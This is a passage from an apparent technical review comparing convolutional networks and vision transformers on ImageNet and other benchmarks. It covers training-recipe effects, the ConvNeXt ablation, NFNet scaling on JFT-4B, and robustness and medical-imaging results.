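On the usual validation images, a paper that used A2 would report that ResNet-50 wins by 0.3 points, and a paper that used T2 would report that DeiT-S wins by 1.2. Both could truthfully state that they trained the two networks identically. The interaction, meaning how much DeiT-S's lead depends on the recipe, is

(80.4 − 79.2) − (79.6 − 79.9) = 1.5 points

If each network has its own recipe, DeiT-S leads by 0.5 points. Dividing that lead between architecture and recipe gives two different answers:

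0.5 = (80.4 − 79.2) + (79.2 − 79.9) = 1.2 − 0.7

0.5 = (79.6 − 79.9) + (80.4 − 79.6) = −0.3 + 0.8

The first term in each line is the architecture's contribution, which is 1.2 points with T2 and −0.3 points with A2. Neither figure is more correct.

Variation between seeds can't explain the interaction. The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 0.1 points for ResNet-50 and 0.2 for DeiT-B. If DeiT-S varies as much as DeiT-B, the standard deviation of the interaction is about 0.3 points, a fifth of the interaction itself. ResNet-50's lead under A2 is much less certain. Its 79.9% came from a seed that scored 0.13 points above the average of 100 others, and with that average it would lead by only about 0.1 points.

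On the new images of ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S beats ResNet-50 under both recipes, by 1.3 points with T2 but only 0.2 with A2. The 0.2-point lead is smaller than the standard deviation across ResNet-50's seeds on that set, which is 0.23. Wightman and colleagues present the whole comparison as an example of "contradictory conclusions".

Other recipes widen the range. DeiT's original recipe gives the transformer its largest lead, and the short A3 recipe puts it far behind.

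| Recipe | Passes | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S | DeiT-S's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 100 | 78.1 | 73.8 | −4.3 |
| A2 | 300 | 79.9 | 79.6 | −0.3 |
| A1 | 600 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 0.2 |
| T2 | 300 | 79.2 | 80.4 | 1.2 |
| DeiT's original | 300 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 1.4 |

The three A recipes favour ResNet-50, but the transformer catches up as the recipes get longer, so it may need more training. A3 also uses smaller images in training than in testing, which could hurt a transformer more because its position codes are specific to one grid of patches.

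### Rebuilding a ResNet step by step

By 2021, the leading vision transformer was Swin, which computes attention within small windows and shrinks the image in stages, much as a convolutional network does. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) asked how much of Swin's advantage over convolutional networks came from attention. They trained two ResNets with a recipe close to those of DeiT and Swin, then changed the layers one step at a time to resemble Swin's, without adding attention. They called the resulting networks ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-B.

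The table shows each step's effect in percentage points. The ResNet-50 figures are averages over three seeds. Depthwise convolution filters each channel separately. GELU and ReLU are activation functions, which transform each unit's output.

| Step | From ResNet-50 | From ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the old recipe | 76.13 | 78.20 |
| New recipe | +2.69 | +2.94 |
| Blocks redistributed between stages | +0.54 | +0.19 |
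| Image cut into patches at the start | +0.15 | +0.26 |
| Depthwise convolution and wider layers | +0.99 | +0.26 |
| Inverted bottleneck | +0.14 | +0.79 |
| Depthwise layer moved, filters enlarged to 7 by 7 | −0.07 | −0.34 |
| GELU instead of ReLU | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Fewer activation functions | +0.65 | +0.52 |
| Fewer normalisation layers | +0.14 | +0.46 |
| Layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation | +0.06 | +0.18 |
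| Separate layers for shrinking the image | +0.50 | +0.25 |
| Final accuracy | 81.97 | 83.60 |
| Swin of similar size | 81.30 | 83.50 |

The training recipe accounts for 2.69 of the 5.84 points of accuracy gained over ResNet-50, and 2.94 of the 5.40 gained over ResNet-200. It also closes about half of the original gap between ResNet-50 and Swin-T. Changes to the layers account for the rest of the gains. No single change dominates, and several have effects too small to distinguish from noise. The large filters, which imitate Swin's wide windows, added no accuracy on balance, but together with an accompanying change they reduced the network's arithmetic by about a tenth.

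This breakdown probably overstates the architecture's contribution. The recipe came from transformers and stayed fixed throughout, so it may have suited the network better as its layers became more like a transformer's. With A2, which also takes 300 passes, ResNet-50 averages 79.72% instead of 78.82%, reducing ConvNeXt-T's lead from the 3.15 points in the table to about 2.2. The comparison for the larger network has the same problem. Wightman and colleagues got 82.4% from the shallower ResNet-152 with extra regularisation, while ResNet-200 reached 81.14% here.

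Liu and colleagues took their Swin accuracies from the original Swin paper. With its final recipe, ConvNeXt led Swin by 0.8 points at the smallest size, 0.1 at the second and 0.3 at the third. Liu and colleagues used a different rate of stochastic depth for each size of ConvNeXt, from 0.1 to 0.5, so these leads depend partly on a tuned regulariser.

A second experiment better isolates the effect of attention. Liu and colleagues arranged ConvNeXt blocks in the layout of a plain ViT, which keeps the same grid of patches throughout, and matched the number of weights. The convolutional versions scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6% at three sizes, and the transformers scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%. The training recipes weren't identical, and the better recipe from *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* would put the two larger transformers 0.2 and 0.4 points ahead. Still, replacing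 attention with convolution made very little difference to accuracy.

### Equal computing on billions of images

Supporters of transformers could reply that ImageNet is too small to show transformers' advantage. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested this with NFNet, a 2021 family of convolutional networks without batch normalisation. They trained NFNets on JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion labelled images, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. They did not change the architecture and tuned little beyond the learning rate and training length.

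The next table compares Smith and colleagues' largest network with published vision transformers trained on JFT-3B. The computing figures are their estimates for pre-training on the same type of chip, Google's TPU-v4.

| Network | Thousand core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | 110 | 90.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | 120 | 90.2 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | 130 | 90.3 |
| ViT-G/14 | 280 | 90.45 |

Repeated augmentation during fine-tuning raised the NFNet to 90.4%. With 50,000 test images, the margin of error on each score is about ±0.26 points, so these networks are equally accurate within that margin.

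Smith and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that pre-trained transformers beat pre-trained convolutional networks in a fair comparison. They attribute the contrary belief partly to comparisons with weak baselines, typically the original ResNet. Their own comparison isn't fully controlled, since the datasets and training recipes differ. It also depends on the hardware, because they had optimised NFNets for TPU-v4 chips, and on the older TPU-v3 the NFNet would apparently need more core hours than ViT-g/14 or SoViT-400m/14. Even so, a large advantage for transformers should have been visible.

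### Advantages that ImageNet accuracy doesn't measure

Two networks with equal accuracy can behave differently on unusual images. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares versions of the transformer DeiT-S and the convolutional network ResNet-50 with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 76.8% and 76.9%. The transformer had seemed better at resisting adversarial attacks, which alter an image to fool the network, but that advantage disappeared once ResNet-50 used the transformer's training recipe. The transformer stayed ahead on images unlike those in the training set, and changing the recipe had little effect there. The paper attributes this remaining advantage to the transformer's attention-based architecture.

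*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) shows that convolutional networks can match or beat transformers on such images by borrowing a few of their design elements, without using attention. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared recent networks of both types, including ConvNeXt, and found no clear winner. The 2021 result therefore seems to reflect a real architectural difference between a transformer and an old ResNet, rather than a difference between attention and convolution.

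The stronger case for transformers is their flexibility. Smith and colleagues concede that a transformer can use similar components for pictures, text and other kinds of data. Liu and colleagues concede a similar advantage in tasks that combine several kinds of input, or that need sparse or structured outputs. These advantages may explain why transformers spread so widely despite the near-tie in accuracy, but removing regularisers or matching recipes on ImageNet can't test them. *ViT-5* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models that link images and language, such as SigLIP-2 and Qwen3-VL, still use essentially the original ViT design.

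### The contest in 2025 and 2026

On ImageNet, neither convolutional networks nor vision transformers have a clear lead when both use modern layers and a modern training recipe. Týbl's 2025 comparison is the most direct recent evidence, despite the doubts about its shared training recipe.

ViT-5, a vision transformer with updated components, is slightly more accurate than ConvNeXt. It scores 82.2% against 82.1% at the smallest size, and 84.2% against 83.8% at the next. At the largest size it leads by 0.6 points but needs 1.8 times as much arithmetic. The ConvNeXt figures were published in 2022. Wang and colleagues aimed to improve transformers rather than to compare the two architectures, and their table again lacks ConvNeXt's accuracy with the newer recipe, which a fair comparison would need.

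*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tests how well networks recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. Among models trained only on ImageNet, convolutional networks and vision transformers again performed similarly, averaging 32.5% and 31.2%, a difference that chance could explain.

The clearest recent evidence of a difference between the two types comes from medical scans. *nnFoundation* (2026) reports a controlled benchmark of both on three-dimensional radiology images, after pre-training on filling in hidden parts of a scan. Larger transformers performed substantially better than smaller ones, while larger convolutional networks gave no consistent benefit. The two types had complementary strengths on local and global tasks, and the team kept both a small convolutional network and a large transformer. Smith and colleagues did not find this scaling advantage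 for transformers in photographs. It could be specific to scans or to this kind of pre-training. Larger convolutional networks may also have needed different regularisation, as SENet-154 probably did under the recipes tuned for ResNet-50.
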